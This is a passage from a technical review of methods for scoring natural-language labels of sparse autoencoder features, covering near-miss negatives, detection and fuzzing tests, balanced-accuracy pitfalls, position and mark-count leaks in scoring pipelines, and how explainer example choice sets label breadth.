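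A test on random text is unlikely to reveal that a feature labelled "words beginning with S" does not fire on "short". If words beginning with "S" make up 5% of tokens and "short" makes up 2% of those, 320 random tokens will contain, on average, about 16 such words and 0.3 occurrences of "short". A larger sample would not help much, because one missing word hardly changes the correlation between simulated and actual activations, even on natural text.

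Many exceptions together would lower the score. If other features had taken over half of the words beginning with "S", the label would be twice as broad as the feature and score about 0.71 on natural text. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Those dictionaries also have the rarest features on average, and a small test is most likely to miss their over-broad labels.

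Absorption also suggests where to look for the exceptions. The "short" feature fires on the word that the "S" feature skips. It also carries first-letter information, so the decoder directions of the two features should partly overlap. Searching for features with similar decoder directions may therefore turn up texts that contain these exceptions.

### Harder counterexamples

EleutherAI tried such a search in 2024. For each feature, the researchers found the ten features with the most similar decoder directions and used those features' strongest examples as negatives. A language model then judged from the label whether whole passages activated the original feature. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% with ordinary negatives to roughly chance, then rose again as the researchers used more distant neighbours.

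Part of this drop may be spurious. Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI did not remove neighbour passages that also activated the original feature, so a correct "yes" on such a passage would count as an error. But the overlap would have to be very large to explain the whole drop. Suppose the model accepts 70% of activating passages and rejects 95% of random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. If it still accepts 70% of activating passages but balanced accuracy is only 50%, it must also be accepting 70% of the neighbour passages. Since the two rates are equal, overlap alone could cause this only if every neighbour passage activated the original feature.

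The extra cost is moderate. EleutherAI estimated that judging five passages per feature with GPT-4o mini would cost 125 dollars per million features, so judging a hundred neighbour passages per feature would cost about 2,500 dollars per million. A full search also has to compare every pair of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size.

A bigger problem is that the test may get harder as the dictionary grows. Splitting tends to give a feature closer neighbours, so the ten nearest features in a large dictionary may resemble it more than the ten nearest in a small one. Nearest-neighbour negatives could therefore penalise large dictionaries, which random negatives favour.

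*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes existing labels as often too broad. It selects sentences by similarity to serve as close negatives and reports that these are better at proving labels wrong. It also refines labels over several rounds, which improves their quality but requires more model calls than writing a label once.

A language model can also help find the counterexamples. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use one to test features that seem to represent reasoning. They suspect that some of these features respond only to surface cues that often accompany reasoning, so they also insert tokens into texts to see what triggers a feature. If a feature responds only to such cues, the label "reasoning" is too broad for it, because plenty of reasoning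 contains none of them.

EleutherAI had a model write ten short texts to fit each label and then counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,000 features, the model failed to produce activating texts. This method tests precision directly and needs few texts, but a model that writes poor examples can fail even with a good label. The model may also miss some of the contexts a label covers. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" but is labeled "stop", the model might write only sentences containing "don't stop", and the over-broad label would pass.

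Generated texts are a poor basis for a complete score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests that use them often count all other texts as negatives, even those that contain the concept, and so tend to use scores that favour narrow labels. They suggest measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does.

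### Measuring precision on natural text

Researchers can also keep the top-and-random set and correct the score for oversampling strong examples. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this oversampling does no harm with a proper correction. One way to correct the score is to weight each token by how much of the corpus it represents.

In the "stop" example, each of the 320 random tokens represents 3,125 tokens in every million, while the five firings in the top passages together represent 20. The label still scores 1 if the random half contains no near miss, but a single near miss lowers the score to about 0.08. The correction gives the right number of near misses on average, but the score for any one feature depends heavily on whether the random half happens to include one.

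More random text makes the corrected score usable, though still imprecise. With 25,000 random tokens, the test would contain about two near misses on average, and the score would fall between 0.3 and 0.6 about four times out of five. Even this precision requires about 390 random passages per feature instead of five.

Gao and colleagues consider precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they use labels that a program can check. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, starts with up to 16 random texts that activate the feature. For each text, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at least half as strongly as the full text does, then checks which tokens in that ending a filler can replace. The label is a collection of token patterns with wildcards. For the "don't stop" feature, the shortest ending should include "don't", because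 "stop" alone would not activate it.

Checking these patterns takes little enough compute to measure both precision and recall, and Gao and colleagues use the method to compare dictionary sizes. It works well for some features and fails for others. One label has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another has 0.06 and 0.05. The main limitation is that the method can capture only very simple patterns, so a low score may mean that the feature has no simple token pattern even though a short English description would fit it.

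### When a near miss is ambiguous

Whether a text is a near miss can depend on how much text the scorer judges at once. One base64 feature prefers letters and another prefers digits, but a passage with a long base64 string will probably activate both. The digit feature's examples are mostly real positives for the letter feature when the scorer judges whole passages, but the digits in them are near misses when it judges single tokens. Running the SAE on each passage shows which features are active, with no need for a language model's judgement.

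Weak activations are also ambiguous. A token that activates a feature at 4% of its maximum counts as a firing if the threshold is zero and as a near miss if the threshold is 5%. Raising the threshold makes the same label look broader, because some weak firings that the label correctly predicted now count as errors.

The wording of the label can also be unclear. The label "stop" might or might not cover "stopped" or the noun in "bus stop". If the feature is inactive on "bus stop", the label is too broad only if it covers the noun, and two scorers may disagree about whether it does.

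Whether absorption makes a label wrong depends on what the label is for. If a researcher wants to predict activations, "words beginning with S" is wrong because the feature doesn't fire on "short", and a test that includes the word should lower the score. If the researcher wants to know what information the network represents, the label may be right and the missing activation may be a defect of the SAE. Adding "except 'short'" would raise the score, but it would mostly describe how the SAE divided up the information, not how the network uses it.

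## Detection, fuzzing and rules that score without reading the label

Detection and fuzzing are yes-or-no tests that cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Researchers can therefore afford to test each feature on more passages, including ones that activate it weakly. But each test misses some labels that are too broad or too narrow, and the way software builds the test passages can reveal the answers.

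### The case for yes-or-no tests

An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier that separates activating passages from the rest. In their view, a predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation where it predicts that the feature will fire, and zero elsewhere.

Whether this is right depends on how steady the firings are. Let $p$ be the firing rate, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. A predictor of this kind that finds every firing accounts for a share

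$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}$$

of the variance. For a rare feature, that is about 92% if $\kappa$ is 0.3 but only 50% if $\kappa$ is 1. The feature in the earlier example that fires at 10 on one use and at 2 on three others has a $\kappa$ of 0.87, so yes-or-no predictions would miss 43% of its variance.

Ignoring strength also makes it easier to spot labels that are too narrow. A label that covers only the strong use of that feature gets a correlation of 0.945, but its recall is 25% in a yes-or-no test with passages from the feature's whole activation range.

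### What the scorer sees and answers

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages in random order. It returns 1 for each passage that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages of 32 tokens, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 random passages in which the feature never fires.

Fuzzing has the same format, except that delimiters mark some of the tokens. In the activating passages, they mark tokens on which the feature fires. The scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label, and the answer is 0 if any doesn't.

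The wrongly marked passages used in fuzzing have changed over time. EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, marked random non-activating tokens in passages that do activate the feature, so the scorer could not use a passage's topic to spot the wrong marks. EleutherAI reported that the scorer failed completely on these passages and suspected that the task was too hard. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, describes its *eleuther_fuzz* score as marking random tokens in passages that do not activate the feature at all. Delphi, EleutherAI's current library, offers both kinds and uses non-activating passages by default.

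Non-activating passages are probably easier to reject, because the whole passage is usually off topic. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as firing on URLs with query parameters, which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing required the scorer to distinguish marked links from marked text that was most likely not a link, while simulation required it to identify which part of the URL activates the feature.

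### Wrong tokens and missing context

A label can score well on detection if it describes the right passages but the wrong tokens. For example, the label "base64 strings" is too broad for both the letter feature and the digit feature described earlier, but it would probably score well for both because long base64 strings contain letters and digits.

Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right tokens but ignores their context. One Gemma 2 9B feature often fires on "is", in phrases such as "this is needed because". Its label, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly accepted the passage when "is" was marked for fuzzing. In detection, where no tokens are marked, it missed those passages and accepted others that contain similar verbs but don't activate the feature.

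However, detection does not reliably give a low score to a label that omits context. In the earlier "stop" example, natural text has 80 near misses per million tokens. A hundred random 32-token passages contain 0.26 of these on average, so about three detection tests in four include none, and the label "stop" passes. Fuzzing is even less likely to reveal the error. If each negative has two marked tokens, the test has 200 marks in negatives, and on average 0.016 of them fall on a near miss. When one does, the scorer should still answer 0 unless the other marked token also fits the label.

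Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than detection does. In an early comparison, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues later compared each test with simulation separately, using 800 labels from a dictionary of 131,000 features. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection, as one would expect if fuzzing and simulation both depend mainly on finding the right tokens.

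Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters judged each label against at least five individual passages per feature. If most of those passages activated the feature, as the wording of the rating scale implies, the ratings mainly reflect recall, and a score's agreement with them is weak evidence that it penalizes over-broad labels.

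### How balanced accuracy hides low precision

Neuronpedia reports fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy, which does not depend on how rare activating passages are in natural text. Precision does.

Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and a scorer accepts 90% of the passages that activate it and 1% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.90 and 0.99, or 0.945. In a million natural passages, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and 9,999 of the 999,900 that do not. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

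In general, with recall $R$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $p$ of passages that activate the feature,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)f}$$

The same scorer behaviour gives these results for features of different rarity:

| Share of passages that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | Precision on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.945 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.945 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.945 | 8% |
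| 0.01% | 0.945 | 0.9% |

These are shares of passages, which are higher than shares of tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 can be active in up to one 32-token passage in 313, which gives a precision of about 22%.

Reporting a different score cannot fix this if the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. With 100 of each, the scorer above accepts 90 activating passages and one non-activating passage, so precision is 99% and F1 is 0.94. On natural text, with one activating passage in 10,000, F1 would be below 0.02. Oikarinen and colleagues found that F1 penalises over-broad labels, but they computed it without making activating inputs artificially common.

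EleutherAI's delphi library logs the counts of right and wrong answers, so a researcher can combine them with the feature's firing rate to estimate natural precision, but the estimate would be very uncertain. Even if the scorer rejects all 100 negatives, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. To show that precision is at least 50% for the feature in the example, a researcher would need about 33,000 negatives with no false alarms. Delphi can also pick negatives that resemble the activating passages. This makes near misses more common, but the measured false-alarm rate is then no longer an estimate of the rate on natural text.

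Balanced accuracy also treats broad and narrow labels very differently. If a label covers $k$ times too many passages and the scorer follows it exactly,

$$\text{BA}_{\text{broad}} = 1 - \frac{(k-1)p}{2(1-p)}$$

and if it covers $k$ times too few,

$$\text{BA}_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For a feature active in one passage in 10,000, a label four times too broad scores 0.99985 and a label four times too narrow scores 0.625. Correlation on natural text would give both about 0.5. The penalty for a broad label is proportional to $p$, the fraction of passages where the feature is active, so at a fixed L0 it shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the penalty for a narrow label stays the same.

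Some researchers instead report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a non-activating one. Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC's penalty for over-broad labels also approaches zero for rare units. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used AUC in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found that detection was the most stable of four scores and fuzzing was unreliable. However, a stable score can miss the same over-broad label in every run.

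### Scoring well from the marks alone

A balanced accuracy far above chance may not show that a label is informative. Chen tested simple rules that use neither the label nor the text, mainly on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each feature had about 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. Most passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating passages the feature activated most strongly on the ninth token, at the centre.

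One rule accepts a passage whenever the centre token is marked. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the passages.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked in the passages given to the scorers, so Chen reconstructed the marks for this comparison from the scoring software's code. In activating passages, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's maximum activation. In non-activating passages, it resets its random-number generator for each passage, so the marks always fall in the same positions and almost never at the centre. Chen had to infer the software version. If the marks in non-activating passages fall at random instead, the centre rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

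A second rule only counts marks, so it doesn't depend on those positions. The software gives each non-activating passage as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up, but it leaves weakly active tokens in the activating passages unmarked. Non-activating passages therefore have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, although Neuronpedia describes the proportions as equal. Accepting every passage whose number of marks differs from the number in the non-activating passages gives a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

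Other pipelines give away the answer in different ways:

| Passages | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
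| Delphi defaults, 50 features | One fixed token has no mark | 0.978 | none stored |
| Delphi defaults, 50 features | Number of marks | 0.944 | none stored |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and not centred, so the centre rule scores close to chance on them. Delphi no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same token in the negatives. For each feature, it also gives the explainer ten of the 50 activating test passages as examples, so part of the test measures how well the label fits passages the explainer has already seen. SAEBench centres its passages but uses detection, which shows no marks.

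Chen also derives an upper limit for any rule $g$ that uses only the marks:

$$\text{BA}(g) \leq \frac{1}{2}\big(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns in activating and non-activating passages. TV, their total variation distance, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no patterns in common. If software copied the mark positions for each non-activating passage from a random activating passage of the same length, TV would be 0 and no such rule could score above 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

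A rule's high score does not prove that the language models use the same cue. For the first 50 features, each of three scorers had only 16 passages in which the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked one. This gives no sign that they relied on the centre, though 16 passages are very few. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features for which the counting rule worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but features that fire sharply might be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

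If scorers use the number of marks, the effect on narrow features may be the opposite of the one expected from centring. A feature that fires on one token per passage gets one mark in both activating and non-activating passages, so the count doesn't help distinguish them. The count is informative when a feature has weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Which features benefit from centred passages

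Centring affects simulation as well. Suppose a simulator predicts 1 on the centre token of every passage and 0 on all other tokens, whatever the label. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens at a centre, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_o$ the mean activations on centre and other tokens, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of all activations. Chen shows that the simulation score is

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c-\mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}$$

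and that, if the feature fires only on centre tokens, this becomes

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\kappa$ is now the standard deviation of the activations on all centre tokens divided by their mean. For the 500 GPT-2 features, this fixed prediction had an average score of 0.732.

The score is highest for features that fire on one token at a steady strength. In 17-token passages, $\pi$ is 1/17, and a $\kappa$ of 0.3 gives a score of 0.955. If a feature instead fires equally strongly on four tokens in every passage, including the centre, the fixed prediction scores 0.45, or 0.27 with eight such tokens. The highest possible score is slightly lower on Neuronpedia's sets, because the feature is inactive in five of the 25 passages. Those zeros raise $\kappa$ to at least 0.5, which limits the score to 0.89 for a feature that fires only at the centre.

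Centred passages may therefore inflate the scores of narrow features most. Splitting often replaces one feature that has several uses with several that have one use each, and these are likely to fire on fewer tokens per passage and at a steadier strength. If so, a scorer that exploits the position would give wider dictionaries an advantage unrelated to their labels. This is an inference from the formula, and Chen did not compare dictionary sizes. The advantage also depends on how often a feature fires within a passage. A feature for commas, for example, fires often across a corpus but perhaps only once or twice in 17 tokens.

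A scorer trained on centred passages may learn to exploit the centring. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 others. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438. It probably relied partly on position, but it still had the passages as input and may also have learned which words tend to activate features in general. On uncentred natural text, the score of the version trained with labels fell to 0.193.

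### Credit for finding the right passage

In simulation sets that mix top and random passages, the difference between active and inactive passages is another cue. OpenAI's published files for GPT-2 XL neurons list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere, which gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen tried this rule only after examining the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it never saw the order of the passages. But the result shows how much of the score a simulator can get from this cue alone, without knowing which tokens matter.

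Chen separates the two abilities by splitting the correlation:

$$r = \eta\,\hat{\eta}\;r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean from its true and predicted activations, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage means. $\eta^2$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

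A predictor that assigns every token its passage's true mean scores exactly $\eta$. The average $\eta$ for the 400 neurons was 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

This part of the score favours a different kind of feature from centring. Suppose half of the passages activate an on-off feature, and it fires on a share $q$ of the tokens in each of them. Then

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}$$

A feature that fires on one token in 64 has an $\eta$ of 0.09, and one that fires on half the tokens has an $\eta$ of 0.58. Features that stay active throughout a passage, such as topic or language features, can therefore score well with a label that identifies the right passages but gives no useful information about tokens. A pipeline that centres its passages and mixes top passages with random ones could favour single-token features in one way and topic features in another.

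### Simulators on natural text

To remove the position cue, Chen built new test sets for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each set had about five activating and five random passages of 64 tokens, with the strongest activation at a random position in each activating passage. Predicting the same position for every feature scored only 0.015, even with the best position chosen after the fact. Joining stored passages together had not removed the cue, because the peaks moved to the centre of each piece.

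The simulators included the open Llama 3.1 8B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. As a control, Chen gave the simulators labels from other features.

| Simulator | OpenAI's passages, 400 neurons | Natural text, 49 features | Natural text, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4, published in 2023 | 0.160 | not run | not run |
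| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both simulators clearly used the labels, since their scores fell nearly to zero when Chen shuffled the labels. On natural text, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 score came from predictions within passages. The result for Llama is weaker. A rule that uses the true activations to pick each feature's best fixed position scored 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features. Two small open models of the same type as Jev scored close to zero on OpenAI's passages and did no better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones.

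Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 is hard to interpret. Distinguishing between passages accounted for 0.027 of it and predictions within passages for only 0.010, and Jev had no lead in rank correlation. Jev's developer does not disclose what data Jev was trained on, and that data may include OpenAI's public files. Chen tested no current closed language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best simulators available now.

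Chen proposes reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the label. A score would count as evidence about the label only if it beats that rule's score and drops to that level or below when the labels are shuffled. Jev itself would fail this test on the stored centred passages, because always predicting the centre token scores higher.

### Whether the cues change the order of features

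Biased passages could raise every feature's score without changing which features score highest. Chen tested this with Jev's simulation scores on the 49 features. The average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on natural text, and 44 features scored lower on natural text. The two sets of scores still ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Scores on the stored passages correlated less strongly, at 0.512, with the scores of the fixed centre prediction. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these results did not show that the position cue reorders features.

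The test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on artificial scores that combined natural-text scores with the position cue, it detected reordering reliably only once the cue's weight reached 0.7. Position also doesn't explain the whole drop in the average, because the stored passages are shorter and a larger share of them activate the feature.

All 49 features also come from one dictionary, and Chen did not test whether the cues affect comparisons between SAEs. Comparisons of dictionary sizes depend on average scores. If centring raised the scores of single-token features most, a dictionary with more of them could get a higher average even if the order of features within each dictionary stayed the same.

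## How the explainer and its examples set the breadth of a label

The tests described so far use a label that has already been written. The label's breadth depends on which activating passages the explainer receives and whether it can find a fine distinction and put it into words.

### Strong examples or the whole range

The feature described earlier has four equally common uses, one of which activates it at 10 and the others at 2. If the explainer receives only the strongest passages, they all come from one use, and the label will leave out the other three. In a random draw from all activating passages, each use supplies about a quarter of the examples. *SAEBench* (2025) combines some of the strongest passages with others sampled in proportion to their activation. For this feature, 62.5% of the sampled passages would come from the strong use and 12.5% from each weak one.

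In 2024, EleutherAI compared several ways of choosing the explainer's example passages. It gave the explainer 10 to 40 passages, taken from the very top activations, from the top 200, from the whole range, or half from the top 200 and half from the whole range. For GPT-2 features, labels written from the top passages alone scored worse on both detection and fuzzing than labels written from the whole range. EleutherAI did not find this surprising, since the test passages also came from the whole range.

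Paulo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more than 500 of the 131,000 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and tested each on 200 passages, chosen as in the detection tests described earlier. The table gives median scores. The embedding score measures how well a small text-embedding model ranks activating passages above the others when the label is used as a search query.

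| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sampled from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest passages only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences between the medians are small compared with the spread between features, where the middle half covers about 0.2 on every score, and labels from the strongest passages do best on the embedding score. Although the medians are similar, labels from the strongest passages were better at rejecting non-activating text and worse at accepting weakly activating text.

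The test is also biased towards wide sampling, since random negatives rarely reveal that a label is too broad for a rare feature. This may explain part of the 0.04 lead in fuzzing. If the test passages had been only those that activate the feature most strongly, as in many simulation tests, the narrow labels would have looked fine.

One feature from the study shows how using only the strongest activating passages can make a label too narrow. Those passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole activation range led to a label that also mentions "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the scorer made no false alarms, a detection score of 0.74 means that it missed about half of the activating passages when using the narrow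 label. The words in the wider label suggest that the feature responds to the letters "buff", though neither label describes this letter pattern.

The other feature fires on text about food, often leftovers. The explainer identified this pattern from the strongest passages, and its label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From random passages, it produced a label about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which would fit almost any English sentence. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to a random label's scores.

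OpenAI's earlier experience with neurons seems to suggest the opposite. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found strongly activating examples more useful to the explainer than random ones. The two results may be compatible, because a random passage often activates a neuron weakly or not at all, whereas EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues drew only from passages that activate the feature. A neuron with several unrelated meanings may also have no good label that covers them all, in which case the best available label describes the meaning that activates it most strongly.

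### Why broad and narrow features suffer differently

When a feature is broad or mixed, the passages that activate it most strongly can miss more of its uses. Sampling more widely helps only if the sample is large enough. If a feature has 20 equally common uses, 10 random passages will show about 8 of them on average, and 40 will show about 17. But 40 passages contain only two examples of each use on average, and the explainer has to find what all the passages share. If the uses are unrelated, the label will probably describe something about grammar or style. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 passages, 0.76 with 40, and 0.75 with 60.

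The wording of the prompt can make this worse. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer to briefly describe what the examples have in common and not to list possible interpretations. But a list may be the only accurate label for a feature with several unrelated uses. EleutherAI found that asking the explainer to think step by step made it focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

How often a feature fires also changes what "the strongest passages" means. Suppose a researcher always draws from the top 1,000 sentences in a corpus of 89 million. Those are about 0.1% of the activating sentences for a feature active in 1% of the corpus, but half of them for a feature active in only 2,000 sentences. Sampling from a fixed number of top passages therefore produces narrow labels mainly for common features. In a wider dictionary, where more features are rare, the same rule comes closer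 to sampling from the whole range of activations.

For narrow features, the problem is that their examples also fit broader labels, and the explainer usually gets no passages that would rule those labels out. In principle, the examples alone can rule them out. In the earlier "stop" case, the feature activates on one in five occurrences of the word. If it fired on every "stop", the chance that ten random examples would all fall within that fifth would be about one in ten million. An explainer could infer that the words before "stop" matter, but it has to detect the pattern and include it in the label.

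Small exceptions are hard to detect from the examples. If "short" makes up 2% of words beginning with "S", a sample of 40 such words will miss it by chance 45% of the time, so its absence gives the explainer almost no evidence of an exception.

Passages that activate a narrow feature sometimes also contain similar tokens that don't activate it. For example, passages that activate the base64 feature for letters also contain unmarked digits, so a careful explainer can exclude digits from its label. This contrast is usually missing for features that respond to a word only in certain contexts, because an inactive "stop" will seldom appear in the same passage as an active one.

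Researchers can supply the missing contrast. Bills and colleagues raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then having it revise the label using the neuron's activations on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer with preferences based on a feature's activations. In its human evaluation, annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings and had to pick the one that activated the feature. The study reports that annotators did this better with its labels than with those of other methods. However, the activating texts all activated the feature strongly, so a label that omits the feature's weaker activations would pass.

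### How much a stronger explainer helps

Bills and colleagues found that more capable explainers got higher scores on average, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than humans. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement with scale as slow. EleutherAI had models label 350 features from a GPT-2 dictionary and had one of its researchers label 35. Better models wrote better labels, open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' labels resembled the researcher's.

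Paulo and colleagues give median scores for four explainers. The human labelled only 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover only 100.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The three best explainers score about the same on fuzzing and detection, but the human is clearly ahead on simulation, which agrees with OpenAI's result for neurons. Perhaps the human's labels specified more precisely which tokens matter, and yes-or-no tests with easy negatives could not detect the difference. If so, the plateau reflects the limits of those tests more than the limits of the explainers. These comparisons also include no model released after 2024, so they do not show how well current models would do.

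A different approach trains a model to label features without reading any examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs with 131,000 features per layer. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. They tested it on 1,550 unseen features. The simulation scores below have standard errors of about 0.01.

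| Source of the label | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with aligned activations | 0.452 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 0.433 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.406 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, without alignment | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 0.364 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.337 |

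Li and colleagues found that a model nearly nine times as large explained features no better than the model they came from, and matched it only after the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activations. They conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals. General capability is therefore not the only limit on how well an explainer labels features.

The trained model's labels scored higher than the labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the training labels. Training on many features probably averages out some individual mistakes, but it would not remove a mistake that most of the labels share, such as leaving out context or weak uses. The simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it may have the same biases.

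The last row of the table is relevant to granularity because a label borrowed from a different feature still scored 78% as high as the feature's own label. Either many features have close counterparts, perhaps in a neighbouring layer, that nearly the same label fits, or the test gives little weight to what distinguishes a feature from similar ones. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not test the labels on near misses.

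### Is the label or the feature at fault?

A label's score is at best a lower bound on how well words can describe a feature, because someone might always find a better label. When the score is low, the feature may be an incoherent mixture, or it may follow a clear rule that the explainer missed. The second possibility matters most for narrow features, since their rules tend to depend on fine distinctions. Wider dictionaries could then score worse because their features are harder to describe, even if those features are more coherent.

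Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate the two by giving each label several scores. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the test compares the feature's activation on them with its activation on natural text. For responsiveness, a language model reads natural texts, some from the feature's strongest examples and the rest from lower percentiles, and rates whether each one contains the concept in the label. Doubtful cases drop out. Both scores use the formula

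$$G = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

where $a_c$ is the activation on a random text with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on a random text without it. A clarity of 0.46 thus means, for a single feature, that a text written to fit the label beats a natural text 73% of the time. Purity is the average precision on the same rated texts, and it is low when texts without the concept activate the feature strongly.

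The pattern of scores suggests why a label fits a feature poorly. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low because texts about belts do not activate it, so the problem is the label. Another feature has low purity even though its label captures its main concept, and Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature is polysemantic, with several unrelated meanings.

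"Belt" probably keeps its high responsiveness and purity because few of the natural texts mention belts in any other sense, so they contain few near misses. Clarity exposes the error in the label because the language model writes near misses itself. But, as in other tests on generated texts, poor examples can give a correct label a low score, and this is more likely for very specific features. Low purity is also ambiguous. The label "buffers" would get a low purity if "Buffy" also activated the feature strongly, even though a single rule about spelling might explain both.

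Puri and colleagues used the scores to compare 1,000 neurons with 1,000 SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE features had higher average purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Many SAE features, like the "belt" feature, had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Their labels were close to the right concept but not precise enough.

They also compared two dictionary sizes, each with Neuronpedia's labels and with labels from their own prompt.

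| Labels | Dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
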